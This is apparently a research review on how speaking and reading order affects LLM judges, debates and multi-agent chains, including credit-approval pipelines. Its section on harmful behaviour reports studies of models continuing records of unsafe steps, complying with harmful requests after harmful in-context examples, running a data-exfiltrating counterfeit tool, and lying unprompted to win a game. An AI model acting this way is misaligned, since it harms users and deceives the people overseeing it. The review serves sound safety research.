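| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

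The direction of a judge's preference can also depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no overall preference in *Reliability without Validity*, but it favoured the first position by 4.7% when comparing spoken dialogues in *MTalk-Bench* (2025). Human judges in that test showed little preference for either.

Position bias is less serious if it only affects near-ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models judged which of two texts would be easier for students, and teachers' ratings showed how much the texts differed in difficulty. Position bias appeared mostly on close pairs. This is reassuring for everyday grading, where one answer is often clearly better, but less so for supervision by debate, which is meant for questions that the judge finds hard and on which both sides may sound convincing.

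Recent evidence on position within debates is thinner. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and compared the results with rankings from a formal method based on how arguments support and attack one another. When the models were given simple instructions, their performance varied with how early or late an argument appeared. Giving them one or more worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced this variation. The test concerned the strength of individual arguments, so it does not show whether such examples would stop a judge from favouring the last speaker.

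### Sequential and simultaneous debates

A simultaneous protocol removes the second speaker's extra reply. Over three rounds, each side can reply to the other's first two speeches but not to the last. Speeches in the same round do not refer to one another, so a script can show them to the judge in either order.

Carro and colleagues compared the two protocols on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in every pair except o3 and Gemini.

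The researchers attribute this to the second speaker's extra reply and unrebutted last word, but it could also come from how they assigned answers. Before each sequential debate, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the opener's own views, and then chose which answer to defend. Openers often chose the answer this judge would prefer over the one they believed, but the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the character in the description. The second speaker had to defend the remaining answer, which was often the one the opener believed.

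If the real judge tended to share the debaters' views, the second speaker would often have had the easier answer to defend. On a typical question, the judge chose the same answer in about 86% of the sequential debates, whichever models were arguing, so defending the favoured answer could be a large advantage. Swapping which model speaks first does not remove the problem, because the new first speaker makes the same kind of choice. Comparing the second speaker's win rate for each answer separately would help show how much of its advantage came from order.

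Carro and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A gap of 0 predicts an even contest, and a gap of 100 predicts that the higher-rated player wins 64% of the time.

| Debater | Rating in sequential debates | Rating in simultaneous debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
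| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |

The protocol hardly affected the top two models, but the bottom two changed places. The ratings predict that GPT-4o would beat Gemini in 49% of sequential debates and 58% of simultaneous ones. Every model opened half of its sequential debates, so any general advantage for the second speaker largely cancels out in these ratings, which mainly show whether a model does relatively better under one protocol than the other. This comparison is imperfect because in the simultaneous debates each model argued for both answers instead of choosing one.

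In response to this finding, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous debates with swapped arguments, citing the risk that a sequential debate would favour the second speaker. The precaution is sensible even if the size of the advantage is uncertain, because the rules of a sequential debate give the two speakers unequal numbers of replies.

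### Whether a panel of judges helps

Using several judges can reduce or increase position bias, depending on how they interact. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two arrangements. In one, a judge scored two answers and then debated its verdict with a critic for three rounds. In the other, several models judged independently, and a "meta-judge" read their judgments before giving a final verdict. The researchers measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped positions.

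Debate made the judges less consistent. Most of the damage usually came in the first round, as in these examples from MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots:

| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
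| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |

Independent judgments worked better. When the meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading four judgments, its consistency on MT-Bench was 81.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 83.3% for Llama and 82.5% for DeepSeek-V3, slightly higher than when each model judged alone. On a second set of comparisons, consistency rose by about six points for GPT-4o-mini and five for DeepSeek-V3, but did not rise for Llama. With only two judgments to read, the meta-judge was generally less consistent than a single judge.

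Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure cannot distinguish a stronger preference for one position from less stable verdicts in general. Their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable whatever the order of the answers. Consistency also fell in their tests of other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, as one would expect if debate had made the judges more erratic. Counting how often each position won before and after the debate would help separate the two explanations.

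A further test suggests that the critic's own sensitivity to order may contribute to the loss of consistency. Ma and colleagues used a Qwen model as the critic, modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench then rose from 79.3% alone to 83.1% after three rounds, whereas it fell to 64.8% when GPT-4o-mini was its own critic. The modified critic was also a different and older model, so some of the improvement could come from differences in how it argued.

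## Order and harmful behaviour

In the experiments so far, a change of order could make a group answer wrongly or a debater lose. Language models also approve loans, install software and assess medical cases, where a bad decision can hurt someone. The credit experiment by Bajaj and colleagues shows that order can change such decisions in a group of agents. Most of the other evidence on order and harmful acts comes from single models.

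### The same applicants in 24 orders

Bajaj and colleagues built 5,760 synthetic credit applications, one for every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Each application went through a chain of four agents, all copies of one model with different instructions. The consumer advocate looked after the borrower's welfare, the data scientist relied on the numbers, the regulator asked for fair and consistent criteria, and the risk manager favoured caution when the evidence was unclear.

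Two Llama models ran in all 24 orders. Qwen 2.5 72B ran in eight, which the researchers chose so that each role came first at least twice and last at least twice. The paper's appendix gives these approval rates:

| Model | Orders | Strictest order | Most lenient order | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
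| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

With the smallest model, about 3,400 more of the 5,760 applications were approved under the most lenient order than under the strictest. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The models ran at a temperature that makes their answers vary, but over so many applications that variation should change an approval rate by only about one percentage point.

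The paper reports inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. The main text puts the 3B model's approval rates between 67% and "above 95%", a range of about 28 points, and gives the 70B models a range of 14 points. The same paragraph cites the appendix's ranges of 59 points and more than 21 points. There are also smaller inconsistencies. One caption gives the 3B model's highest rate as 97.8%, and the appendix gives Qwen's range as 21.2 points. All of these figures show that order made a difference, but for the smallest model one estimate of the range is about twice the other.

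Because the last agent decides, reordering the chain also changed which role decided. Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each acts alone, which would make this change less important. However, they give no figures for this, and elsewhere they describe the single-agent condition as one model deciding directly from the application, without mentioning the four roles.

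A better check would compare only orders with the same last agent. Each role comes last in six of the 24 orders, and each of the other roles comes first in two of those six. The comparison would show how much the first speaker matters when the decision-maker stays the same, and it would need no new runs.

An approval rate alone does not show whether a speaking order did harm. If an order makes the models stricter, they can turn away people who would have repaid, and if it makes them more lenient, they can lend to people who cannot repay. The applications had risk labels from a fixed formula, so the researchers could have counted both kinds of error for each order, but they reported only approvals by order.

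### Whether larger models follow earlier agents more

Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models defer more to earlier agents, so order matters at least as much for them as for smaller models. In their chains, agents using the 3B model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Agents using models of 70B parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

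The appendix does not support the claim about order, since the range of approval rates was much smaller for the larger models. The larger models could still defer more to earlier speakers. If every later agent repeats the first agent's decision, the approval rate in each order is the first agent's own rate, and the range depends on how differently the four roles decide when they speak first. A larger model might play the four roles more alike, which would narrow the range.

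High agreement does not prove deference either, because copies of one model may reach the same decision independently. But the ranges in approval rates show that independent decisions cannot fully explain the agreement. The Llama 70B chain approved 93.2% of applications in one order and 71.5% in another. If its agents agreed almost perfectly in every order, each role must have changed its decision on at least a fifth of the applications, depending on its place in the chain and what it had read.

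The same reasoning applies to the 3B model. Its agents agreed only about 90% of the time, so a role's approval rate could differ from the group's by up to ten points in each order. Subtracting 20 points from the 59-point range shows that each role changed its decision on at least 39% of applications, a higher minimum than for the larger model. With the ranges in the main text, the minimums are about 8% for the 3B model and 14% for the 70B model, which reverses the comparison. These are only lower bounds, so neither pair shows which model deferred more. Determining that would require comparing each agent's decision in the chain with the one it makes alone on the same application.

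### Continuing a record of unsafe steps

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found a clearer link between capability and following in newer models, but it tested each model alone, with a record of earlier actions to read. In each of its 100 scenarios, the record shows three harmful steps, and the model chooses the next step from two safe options and two unsafe ones. In one scenario, the record describes asking for a leaked exam, paying for it and using it to plan revision. The safe options are to tell the instructor or hand the matter to the university's integrity office, and the unsafe ones are to quietly keep using the exam or share the answers with friends.

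Seventeen models faced each scenario under two prompts, with explicit reasoning turned off where possible. One prompt was neutral. The other added a single sentence, which required the model's behaviour to stay consistent with the strategy in the record. The table shows how often six of the models chose an unsafe option:

| Model | Neutral prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
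| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |

The harmful record alone did not lead Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 to make an unsafe choice. The added sentence alone also had little effect, as no model chose an unsafe option more than 8% of the time after three safe steps. Together, they made unsafe choices more common, and among the Claude and GPT-5 models, the more capable ones were affected most.

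This result only weakly supports the idea that stronger models defer more to other agents, because a more capable model may just follow the added sentence more reliably. The sentence also refers to "your behaviour", which presents the record as the model's own past, so the result may reflect inertia more than conformity.

Rodríguez Salgado also retested five models with the four options in three other orders, to check that the models were not just choosing by position. With the added sentence, the unsafe rate fell by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 points for Qwen 3.6 Flash, and no more than 1 point for the other three. Under the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 76% to 47%. Rodríguez Salgado states that the gap between the two prompts stayed within a few points for every model, but Gemini's gap grew from 24 points to about 53. The main finding still holds with the options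 reordered, despite the large change in Gemini's rate.

A further test replaced some of the harmful steps in the record with safe ones and kept the added sentence. After one harmful step, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe option every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time, and GPT-5.5 at most 3%. After two, Claude did so 98% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. According to the paper's labels, the harmful steps came last in every mixed record, so the test cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their position. A record with one harmful step followed by two safe ones would help separate them.

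### Harmful examples near the end of the prompt

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) changed the position of harmful examples while keeping their number constant. They gave four models a conversation with 64 exchanges, followed by a new harmful request. The assistant had helped with a harmless request in half of the exchanges and with a harmful one in the other half. Dai and Patel used 1,404 final requests, each with two different selections of examples.

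Three of the models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, just before the new request, less often when the two kinds were mixed, and least often when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. Putting them last instead of first raised the harmful compliance rate by about 35 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Order made little difference for the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely complied in any arrangement.

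The first and middle positions gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the effect depended mainly on whether the model had just read harmful examples. This resembles the last-position advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for finished answers. But the examples were labelled as the model's own earlier replies rather than as messages from other agents, so a model might respond differently to a group transcript.

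In their other tests, Dai and Patel put the harmless examples first and the harmful ones last, the order that produced the most compliance. They still found that adding harmless examples made Llama and Gemma less compliant. The effect might have been larger if those examples had come last, closer to the final request.

### A counterfeit tool at the top of the list

Harmful material can be more dangerous in an early position when a model has to choose what to read. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document, and a choice of three similar programs for each job. All three produced the correct output, but one was a counterfeit that also did something the task forbade, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file. The agent could inspect the code before running it. The researchers varied the display order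 so that the counterfeit appeared equally often in each position.

Across 20 models and five kinds of task, agents ran the counterfeit in 162 of 500 trials when it was listed first, 2 of 500 when second and 3 of 500 when third. An evaluator who always listed it last would have missed almost all of the failures. An evaluator who checked only the output would also have missed them, because every agent that ran the counterfeit completed its task.

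An initial experiment with four models suggests why the first place mattered so much. Agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 180 trials, each time after looking at only one program. They never ran it in the 101 trials in which they compared all three. Because the agents had chosen how much to inspect, the researchers then told them to compare every program. With the counterfeit listed first, this instruction reduced failures from 27 in 60 trials to none. It was less effective when the harmful code was in a separate file that the program loaded. Across tests that placed the code at different depths, it reduced failures from 34 to 9 in 216 trials.

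The agents in this test had to open the programs one by one, so a program further down the list might never enter the prompt. In a debate, every message is already in the model's prompt.

Newer models did much better when they had a choice, but several of them still ran the counterfeit when the researchers removed the safe alternatives:

| Older and newer model | Older, counterfeit first of three | Newer, counterfeit first of three | Newer, only the counterfeit available |
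|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and K3 | 22 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| MiniMax M2.5 and M3 | 17 of 25 | 2 of 25 | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |

Seven models never ran the counterfeit when they could choose among three programs. When only the counterfeit was available, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials. They avoided it in the other 120, so their avoidance did not depend entirely on having an alternative. Still, a system can be unsafe even if order does not affect its behaviour.

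### Lying before or after the other player moves

Order can also change what an agent can gain from deception. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play Matching Pennies, a game in which each player picks A or B. The model wins if the choices match, and the other player wins if they differ.

In the standard version, the model chose first, then sent a message, and then the other player chose. If the model picks A but writes that it picked B, an opponent who believes the message will pick A to differ, and the model wins. In the other version, the opponent chose before the model wrote its message, so a lie could not help. The researchers never told the models to deceive. Each model played each version 144 times.

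Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often when the message came before the opponent's move. At a 5% significance threshold, about one of the 18 would be expected to do so by chance. The same eleven also misreported more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where no choice earned any points. These results suggest that the models lied more when a lie could earn them points.

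This experiment varied the order of moves in a game, not the speaking order in a group. Only the model sent messages, and its opponent was not a language model. A similar incentive could arise in a sequential debate, though the experiment did not test this. An agent that speaks early can mislead everyone after it, while the last agent can mislead only a judge or the agents in a further round. Most of the models tested were old, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

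### Strong reviewers at the start of a medical chain

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied a group of agents that checks medical questions for safety. Agents in the first tier assess the risk and can pass a case up to a second tier, which can pass it to a third. Another agent then reads all the assessments and writes the final answer.

The researchers compared different ways of assigning stronger and weaker models to the tiers. Putting the strongest models in the first tier was nearly as safe as using the strongest model in every tier, while putting the weakest models first was less safe. According to the paper's abstract, the better assignment had an advantage of "over 2%".

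Besides reading order, this swap changes which model decides whether a case gets further review. Suppose the first tier settles 70 of 100 cases and passes 30 to the second. A strong model makes mistakes on 10% of cases and a weak one on 20%. With the strong model first, there are 7 mistakes in the first tier and 6 in the second, or 13 in total. With the weak model first, there are 14 and 3, or 17 in total. The strong-first order is safer even though neither model has influenced the other.

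Kim and colleagues also removed agents from each tier, and safety fell most when they removed the whole first tier. This fits the idea that early review matters, but removing the first tier also removed more agents, since it had three and the third tier had only one.

### Refusals in a group

None of these experiments shows whether speaking order changes how often a group refuses harmful requests. A direct test would give the same agents the same harmful requests in different speaking orders and measure how often the group complies in each. Searches of research papers posted since 2025 found no such test.

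The results from single models are not a substitute, because the effect in a group could go in either direction. Suppose agent A would refuse a request if it answered alone, while B and C would carry it out. The last agent decides what the group does:

| Position of A | Each agent copies the message before it | Each agent keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | the group refuses | the group complies |
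| Last | the group complies | the group refuses |

If agents copy one another, the cautious agent protects the group best by speaking first. If they do not, it has to speak last, because the last speaker makes the decision. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, and they may copy refusals more or less readily than quiz answers. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, which could make a refusal harder to overturn. An agent might also treat an earlier agent's compliance as a sign that the request is acceptable.

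Several studies come close to testing whether speaking order affects harmful behaviour, but they vary something else or measure a different outcome. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent asked another to fulfil unsafe requests, and responders with lower status complied more often than those with higher status. Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders in their political debates, but measured attitudes, not harmful acts. Attack studies do not test this either, because they either reorder what a single model reads, as Bounite and Iklassov (2026) did in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, or keep the order of the debaters fixed, as Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) did in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*.

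*Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports how often agents in a group refused at different points in an escalating, coercive scenario. In one English-language condition, the refusal rate was between 37% and 75% at turns 5 and 6, fell to 2% by turn 13 and rose to 75% at turn 14. The agents faced different events at each turn, so these swings do not measure an effect of order. At turns 12 and 13, for example, they had to make concrete decisions, and they tended to object in principle but still go along.

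There is also direct evidence that groups can behave differently from their members on moral questions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents were more willing to approve of breaking moral norms after six rounds of discussion than the same model was alone. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked groups of six agents how much they agreed with statements about accepting harm for a greater good. For most of the models tested, the answers a model gave alone did not reliably predict the group's answers.

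The agents in *MAEBE* spoke in turn for four rounds. The researchers shuffled the speaking order for every new group to average out its effects, and did not estimate them. Each mixed group had one agent from each of six models, and the researchers ran 12 groups per question. If they recorded the orders, sorting the transcripts by which model spoke first would give an estimate of how the opening speaker affects a group's moral judgments, but not its refusals.

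## Ways to make a system depend less on order

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the order for every case, as Erisken and colleagues did with their groups. Shuffling adds no expense and stops any one agent from always speaking first. It may also leave average accuracy about the same. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports 86.9% accuracy with a new random order for every question and 87.2% in its main setting. But shuffling alone doesn't make individual results steadier. If a lender shuffled the four credit agents, two identical applicants could still get different decisions.

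### Independent answers first

If every agent answers before reading the others' answers, there is no speaking order to vary. Bajaj and colleagues tested this with a parallel committee, in which a judge combines four separate recommendations. The committee takes one more model call than the chain, but its first four calls can run at the same time.

| Model and design | All applicants approved | Low credit scores | High credit scores |
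|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain (average over orders) | about 81% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, committee | 98.3% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, committee | 81.7% | 75% | 90% |

The 3B committee approved almost everyone, which makes it useless to a lender. It would still pass a test for equal approval rates across groups, because the rates can't differ much when nearly all applicants are approved. The 70B committee still distinguished good risks from bad ones, and its overall approval rate was close to the 83.1% average of the 70B chains.

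Bajaj and colleagues blame the small judge, which they say tends to approve when the recommendations conflict, but they do not report how the four agents voted. If the 3B agents approved nearly everyone when they worked separately, the judge merely followed their recommendations. Replacing the judge with a fixed rule, such as approval by at least three of the four agents, would help distinguish these explanations.

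They also write that the committee eliminates the variation between orders entirely, but they ran only one committee per model and did not vary the order in which the judge reads the four recommendations.

Agents in a committee also can't learn from one another, and that learning mattered in the trip-planning meetings. A compromise is to collect independent answers and then hold a debate. Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, did this with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each agent began with an answer and a reason that the model had produced earlier, and could read all three answers.

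In one setting, two agents started with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, so a majority vote before the debate would have been right every time. After a debate in which the wrong agent always spoke first, the majority was right only 68.7% of the time. The model had given inconsistent answers to these questions when answering alone, which probably made its answers easier to overturn. Kimura and colleagues did not test the reverse order, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from speaking order. But putting independent answers in the transcript did not stop the debate from overturning correct majorities.

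### The most agreed answer last

Zhang and colleagues designed a method called Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC) to use the advantage of the last position without an answer key. It treats the answer that most agents share as the one most likely to be right. Before each round of debate, the script does the following:

1. It scores each agent by how many others gave the same answer. In the paper's notation, agent i's score is Σ Pr(Vᵢ = Vₖ), summed over every other agent k, where V is an agent's current answer. When each agent has given one definite answer, every term is 1 or 0, so the score is a simple count.
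2. It puts the agent with the highest score at the bottom of the list.
3. It sorts the remaining agents above it, from the lowest score to the highest.
4. It runs the round, then repeats the process with the new answers if there is another round.

Suppose five agents answer the treasure-chest question, and the script breaks ties alphabetically:

| Agent | Answer | Others who agree | Place in the list |
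|---|---|---|---|
| B | 560 | 0 | 1st |
| D | 225 | 0 | 2nd |
| A | 595 | 2 | 3rd |
| C | 595 | 2 | 4th |
| E | 595 | 2 | 5th |

The prompts for B and D now each end with three matching correct answers. If all five answers were shuffled, the last one would be correct only 60% of the time.

Suppose that A, C and E had all made the same mistake and written 560, while B had written the correct answer, 595. The script would put 560 last every time, whereas a shuffled list would put 595 last one time in five. MADC therefore strengthens whichever answer is already most common. This is a risk when the agents are copies of one model, because copies often share their mistakes.

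Across nine models, MADC raised accuracy over a fixed order by an average of 3.1 points on Logical Deduction, 2.7 on Geometric Shapes and 1.2 on MATH-500. These gains are roughly 25–40% as large as those from the correct-last order. MADC never did worse than the fixed order, and it needs no extra model calls or changes to the prompts. But it needs answers that a script can compare, so it would be hard to apply to essays or plans.

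The three largest gains look less impressive beside a simpler alternative, a majority vote over separately sampled answers with no debate:

| Model and task | Vote without debate | Debate, fixed order | Debate with MADC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Geometric Shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Logical Deduction | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Logical Deduction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |

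In all three cases, the fixed-order debate had done much worse than no debate, and MADC made up most of the difference. Across all 27 combinations of model and task, MADC beat the vote in 21, tied in one and lost in five, and it scored 2.1 points higher on average.

### Speaking orders set during the debate

A script can also choose the speaking order during the debate. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared a sequential protocol, a simultaneous one, and a simultaneous one with ranking. In the ranked version, a judge scored the messages from the first round. Agents with higher scores were more likely to get an early turn in the second round, and the agent with the lowest score had to stay silent.

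Three small models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation, with five runs per event. The study scored consensus from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (full agreement) by how much the variance of the forecasts shrank between the two rounds. The ranked protocol scored 0.647, the sequential one 0.434 and the simultaneous one 0.359. Agents that never read one another scored 0.325.

The new turn order probably contributed little to the ranked protocol's high score. The protocol is simultaneous and the second round was the last, so no agent could react to the new order. Silencing the lowest-ranked agent is a more likely cause. For example, if three agents forecast 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 points, and the third is silenced and the measure leaves out its forecast, consensus comes to 0.98 even though no agent has changed its forecast. Zargari Marandi did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from the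 results whether the agents converged on better forecasts.

Kimura and colleagues had each agent rate from 0 to 9 how urgently it needed to speak, and the script gave the next turn to the agent with the highest rating. In a further version, the script revealed each message one sentence at a time. If another agent interrupted, the script discarded the rest of the message.

| Starting answers | Fixed order | Order by urgency | Urgency with interruptions |
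|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| One wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

The comparison favors the urgency rule, because agents with wrong answers always spoke first in the fixed order. A fixed order that started with a right agent might have narrowed the gap. The gain from interruptions is easier to interpret, since both urgency versions chose speakers the same way. When two agents had started out wrong, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener to the right answer and 7.1% led one away from it.

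Interruptions require a lot of extra text, however, because every listening agent has to write a new private plan after each sentence. The experiment's 500-token limit applied only to the debate's public text, not to these plans.

### Agents that are harder to sway

A developer may be unable to move a strong agent to the front, for example because its job is to review the others' work. Xu and colleagues tried to protect a strong agent that spoke after two weak ones by changing its personality prompt. They used a low-agreeableness prompt to instruct an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it saw strong counter-evidence, and a high-agreeableness prompt to instruct it to accommodate others and move towards compromise.

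Compared with the same speaking order without prompts, the results changed by this many percentage points:

| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

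The method in the last row had the largest effect on influence but raised accuracy only half as much as the method in the first row. This can happen because the weak side is sometimes right. The invented figures below cover 100 questions on which the two sides disagree. The strong agent is right on 50, the weak side on 20, and neither on 30. The first three rows below show how often the group settles on the strong agent's answer.

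| | No prompts | Strong less agreeable | Strong less, weak more agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the strong agent is right | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| When the weak side is right | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| When both are wrong | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Strong agent's influence | 60% | 70% | 73% |
| Questions the group gets right | 55 | 59 | 56 |

Making the strong agent firmer mostly keeps it from dropping right answers. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well only leads them to give up three right answers of their own. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and point out that the group did better than the strong agent alone even without prompts, so the weak agents must have contributed something. The two versions differ in accuracy by only about 68 of 7,980 debates.

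They also tested extraversion, with prompts that told agents to present their reasoning either assertively or cautiously. More extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications. Whichever side received an extraversion prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence, whether the prompt called for high or low extraversion, possibly because both versions describe how to revise an answer, which may have made revising seem expected. Making the weak agents less extraverted gave the best result, raising accuracy by 0.78 points.

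Three things limit the value of these prompts. First, putting the strong agent at the front gave 68.78% accuracy without a prompt, compared with 68.08% for the best prompt. Second, the gain may depend on the wording. Xu and colleagues tried a shorter prompt that only told the strong agent to be low in agreeableness, and they tested it on one team, GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash. The strong agent's influence rose from 80.4% without a prompt to 82.7%, but the group's accuracy fell slightly, from 74.4% to 74.2%. Third, they never tested the prompts with the strong agent speaking first. A firmer agent might do better in that position too, and the gap between the two orders would then remain.

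The developer also has to know which agent is stronger. Making the weak agents firmer by mistake cost 2.42 points of accuracy.

### Averages over several orders

A more general remedy is to run the same case in several orders and combine the results. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows how this works for a judge that compares two answers on a scale from −2 to 2. If q is the judge's preference for one answer and b is its preference for the first position, the score for the first position is q + b when that answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the difference between the two scores is q, so the position bias cancels.

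Suppose answer X should score 0.5 points higher than answer Y, but the judge gives an extra point to whichever answer comes second. In the second row, the judge also overrates Y by 0.8 points because Y is longer.

| Judge's faults | X's lead when listed first | X's lead when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Position bias and length bias | −1.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

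Averaging gives the right verdict in the first row but the wrong one in the second, because the length bias affects both orders. The first row also shows an advantage of averaging scores over counting votes. The two verdicts would tie at one vote each, but X still has the higher average score. The position bias cancels only approximately when a score would go past the end of the scale.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, prove a more general version of this for probabilities. The expected squared error after averaging a sample of orders is the sum of the error that would remain after averaging every possible order and the variation that remains because the sample is incomplete. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other. A single order has an average squared error of (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20. Averaging the two probabilities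 gives 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.04 came from order. Further averaging cannot reduce the remaining 0.16 because both orders are already included.

The gains can still be large. Yuan and Yuan averaged over six orders on multiple-choice questions with six options. This raised accuracy from 64.0% to between 68.3% and 69.6% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 69.8% to between 74.1% and 76.5% for Gemma-4-31B, depending on which six orders they used. When the orders moved each option through every position in turn, 13.5% of Qwen's variation between orders remained in the average. With another set of six, which also balanced which options stood next to each other and included every order's reverse, 5.2% remained.

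These tests involved one model reading a list. Averaging over speaking orders takes more model calls, because the script has to rerun the whole debate for each order. A debate with three agents and four rounds takes 12 calls, and running it in all six orders takes 72. Running the four credit agents in all 24 orders would take 96 calls instead of four.

Combining a few orders may not be enough when the list is long. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose among eight candidate database queries, which can be listed in 40,320 orders. When the researchers shuffled the starting list, the model chose the same candidate only 23% of the time, even after combining several orders. Comparing the candidates in smaller groups raised this to 29%, while random choice would give about 13%. Some candidates may have been equally good, so a change of choice was not necessarily a mistake.

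Another option is to combine judges whose position biases point in opposite directions. In a simulation in *BayesJudge*, one judge that favoured the first position and one that favoured the second had a joint error of 0.082, compared with 0.110 and 0.130 when either was paired with an unbiased judge. *BayesJudge* reports that the two opposed judges together beat every single judge, but in its figures the judge that favoured the second position had an error of only 0.078 alone. The method estimates each judge's bias from swapped pairs and corrects for it, so one judge with a consistent bias may be enough.

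### Cases to send to a person

A developer can also run each case in two orders and send it to a person if the results differ, instead of averaging them. The number of cases a person has to review depends on the model. For the four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, it would have been between about 290 and 640 of their 1,200 pairs. For the credit chain with Llama 3.1 70B, running the strictest and the most lenient order would flag at least 1,250 of the 5,760 applications.

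Newer judges may need much less correction for order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers were swapped. One answer in each pair was known to be better, so order might matter more when the answers are closer in quality. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and all eight were sensitive to the swap. But these models are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, so running them in both orders would still cost about an eighteenth as much as running a language model once.

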